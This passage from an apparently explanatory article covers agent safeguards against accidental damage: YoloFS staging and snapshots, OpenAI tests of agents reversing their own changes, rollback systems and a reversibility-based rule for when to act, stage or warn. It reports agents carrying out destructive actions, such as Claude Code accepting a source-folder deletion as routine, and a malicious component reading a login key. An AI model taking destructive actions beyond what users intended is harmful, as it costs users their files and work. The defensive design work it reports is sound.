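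Users' approval decisions contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Limits of the agent software contributed to 218 reports and model errors to 168, so closer attention from users would have addressed only part of the problem.

Where the reports were clear on the point, 83 percent of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40 percent of the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. If noticing and recovery were independent, u would be about 0.5 (0.83 × 0.60), slightly too low for acting with undo to beat a refusal with no downside in the archive example. The true value may be lower, because people rarely report losses they haven't noticed. But recovery was a much bigger obstacle than noticing,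 and software can improve recovery.

The researchers built a filesystem called YoloFS to do this. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it can record what a command actually changes, whatever the command looks like. YoloFS does three things:

- It stages every change. The agent sees its own edits and deletions, but the original files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
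- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
- It asks the user before the agent opens certain files. The prompt names the file, and the user's answer can apply to any later command that tries to open it.

The third feature is a confirmation prompt, which YoloFS needs because undo can't reverse an agent's reading of a password. Suppose the agent runs an ordinary build command and a malicious component tries to read the user's login key. YoloFS stops and asks the user whether to allow the read. If the component also alters a settings file, YoloFS stages the change, and the agent or the user can discard it later.

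The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

In the other three, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. For instance, it took the deletion of a source folder as a normal part of deployment. The researchers count the harm as prevented in all 11 projects because the user could still reject the staged changes, but no users took part in the test. If users caught 60 percent of the three remaining cases, YoloFS would prevent the damage in about 9.8 of 11 projects on average. If they caught 13.6 percent, the average would be about 8.4. Most of the protection therefore came from showing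 the agent the consequences of its commands, which doesn't tire users.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. It succeeded in 99 percent of tasks with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 responses. These counts cover only the interruptions that held up the agent, not the review at the end. After a long session, that review might list hundreds of files, and users could get into the habit of accepting it unread.

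YoloFS also offers little direct help to the owner of the mail archive. It covers files on a Linux computer, not a mail provider's servers, and the 290 reports exclude cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. An agent that saw the lease among the deleted files might well think the user had asked for its deletion.

### Agents that reverse their own work

Without a system like this, users may have to ask the agent to undo its changes from memory. OpenAI tested this in April 2026 on long, difficult coding sessions in which the agent had to reverse its own changes and leave the user's alone. Scores run from 0 to 1. The first row comes from a separate test of whether models avoid accidental destruction.

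| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reversed its changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 did much better, but it still failed in nearly half of these hard cases when asked to "put everything back". GPT-5.3-Codex was good at avoiding damage but almost never reversed its changes perfectly, so skill at one is poor evidence of skill at the other. Newer models may do better, but restoring a saved copy doesn't depend on the model's memory.

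Several recent systems therefore save the earlier state automatically. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into transactions so that the software can cancel them together, and its rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation as well as its files, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that hit a tool failure late in a task went back to the start of the interrupted turn and then completed 27 or 29 of 30 goals correctly, depending on the version of rollback.

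These results show that rollback can be fast and reliable in a controlled environment. They concern failures that the software detects, so they do not estimate how often a user would notice an unwanted action in time.

*POLAR* (2026) uses undo to improve the confirmation prompt itself. Before an agent acts, POLAR looks for steps that would reverse the action and shows them to the person deciding. A prompt such as "I can restore this folder from the bin until June 30" would help a user more than a general warning that deletion may be risky. However, the tested version didn't fully simulate the state after the action, so the steps it shows might fail.

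### Choosing between undo, review and a warning

Waghmare and Sufi propose a rule based on reversibility. The agent acts freely if its action changes nothing, and acts and then notifies the user if it can restore everything. If it can only compensate for a change, it asks first or works within an agreed budget. If recovery would be difficult, it asks every time. It never does anything irreversible without explicit authorisation.

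On its own, this rule would produce too many prompts. A two-word thank-you email to a client is irreversible, but few people want to approve each one. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that it would have produced 1,904 prompts, slightly more than a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have. They say that checking reversibility doesn't replace judging how serious the harm could be.

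The cost model shows how the two combine. With the archive's other figures and a catch rate of 60 percent, a prompt is worth its cost only if the possible loss exceeds about $25 when there is no undo. With an undo that works 70 percent of the time, the loss has to exceed about $83, and with one that works 95 percent of the time, about $500. The exact amounts depend on invented figures, but the pattern suggests a fairly simple rule:

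- **Act and offer undo** when the agent can restore everything that matters and the user is likely to notice a mistake in time. Moving files, changing labels and editing a private document usually qualify. If the possible loss is trivial, the agent can act even without undo.
- **Stage and review** when many small changes make sense only together, such as a reorganised folder, a set of draft replies or a full shopping cart. The user should see the result before it reaches anyone else.
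- **Warn and wait** when the loss could be serious and the agent can't reliably reverse it. This covers large payments, sensitive disclosures and permanent deletions. It also covers losses that the user probably wouldn't discover until the undo period had ended.

Under this rule, the agent should warn the user about the lease first and still use the thirty-day bin, because the possible loss is $500 and the user may not miss the document for months. If the agent saves the lease elsewhere beforehand, there is much less reason to warn.

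The agent also has to check that it can undo the action. The deletion of the Davidov family's photographs bypassed the computer's Trash, so they could not be recovered from there. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, an action counts as restorable through a backup only after the software confirms that the backup succeeded. If the backup fails, the action returns to its stricter class.
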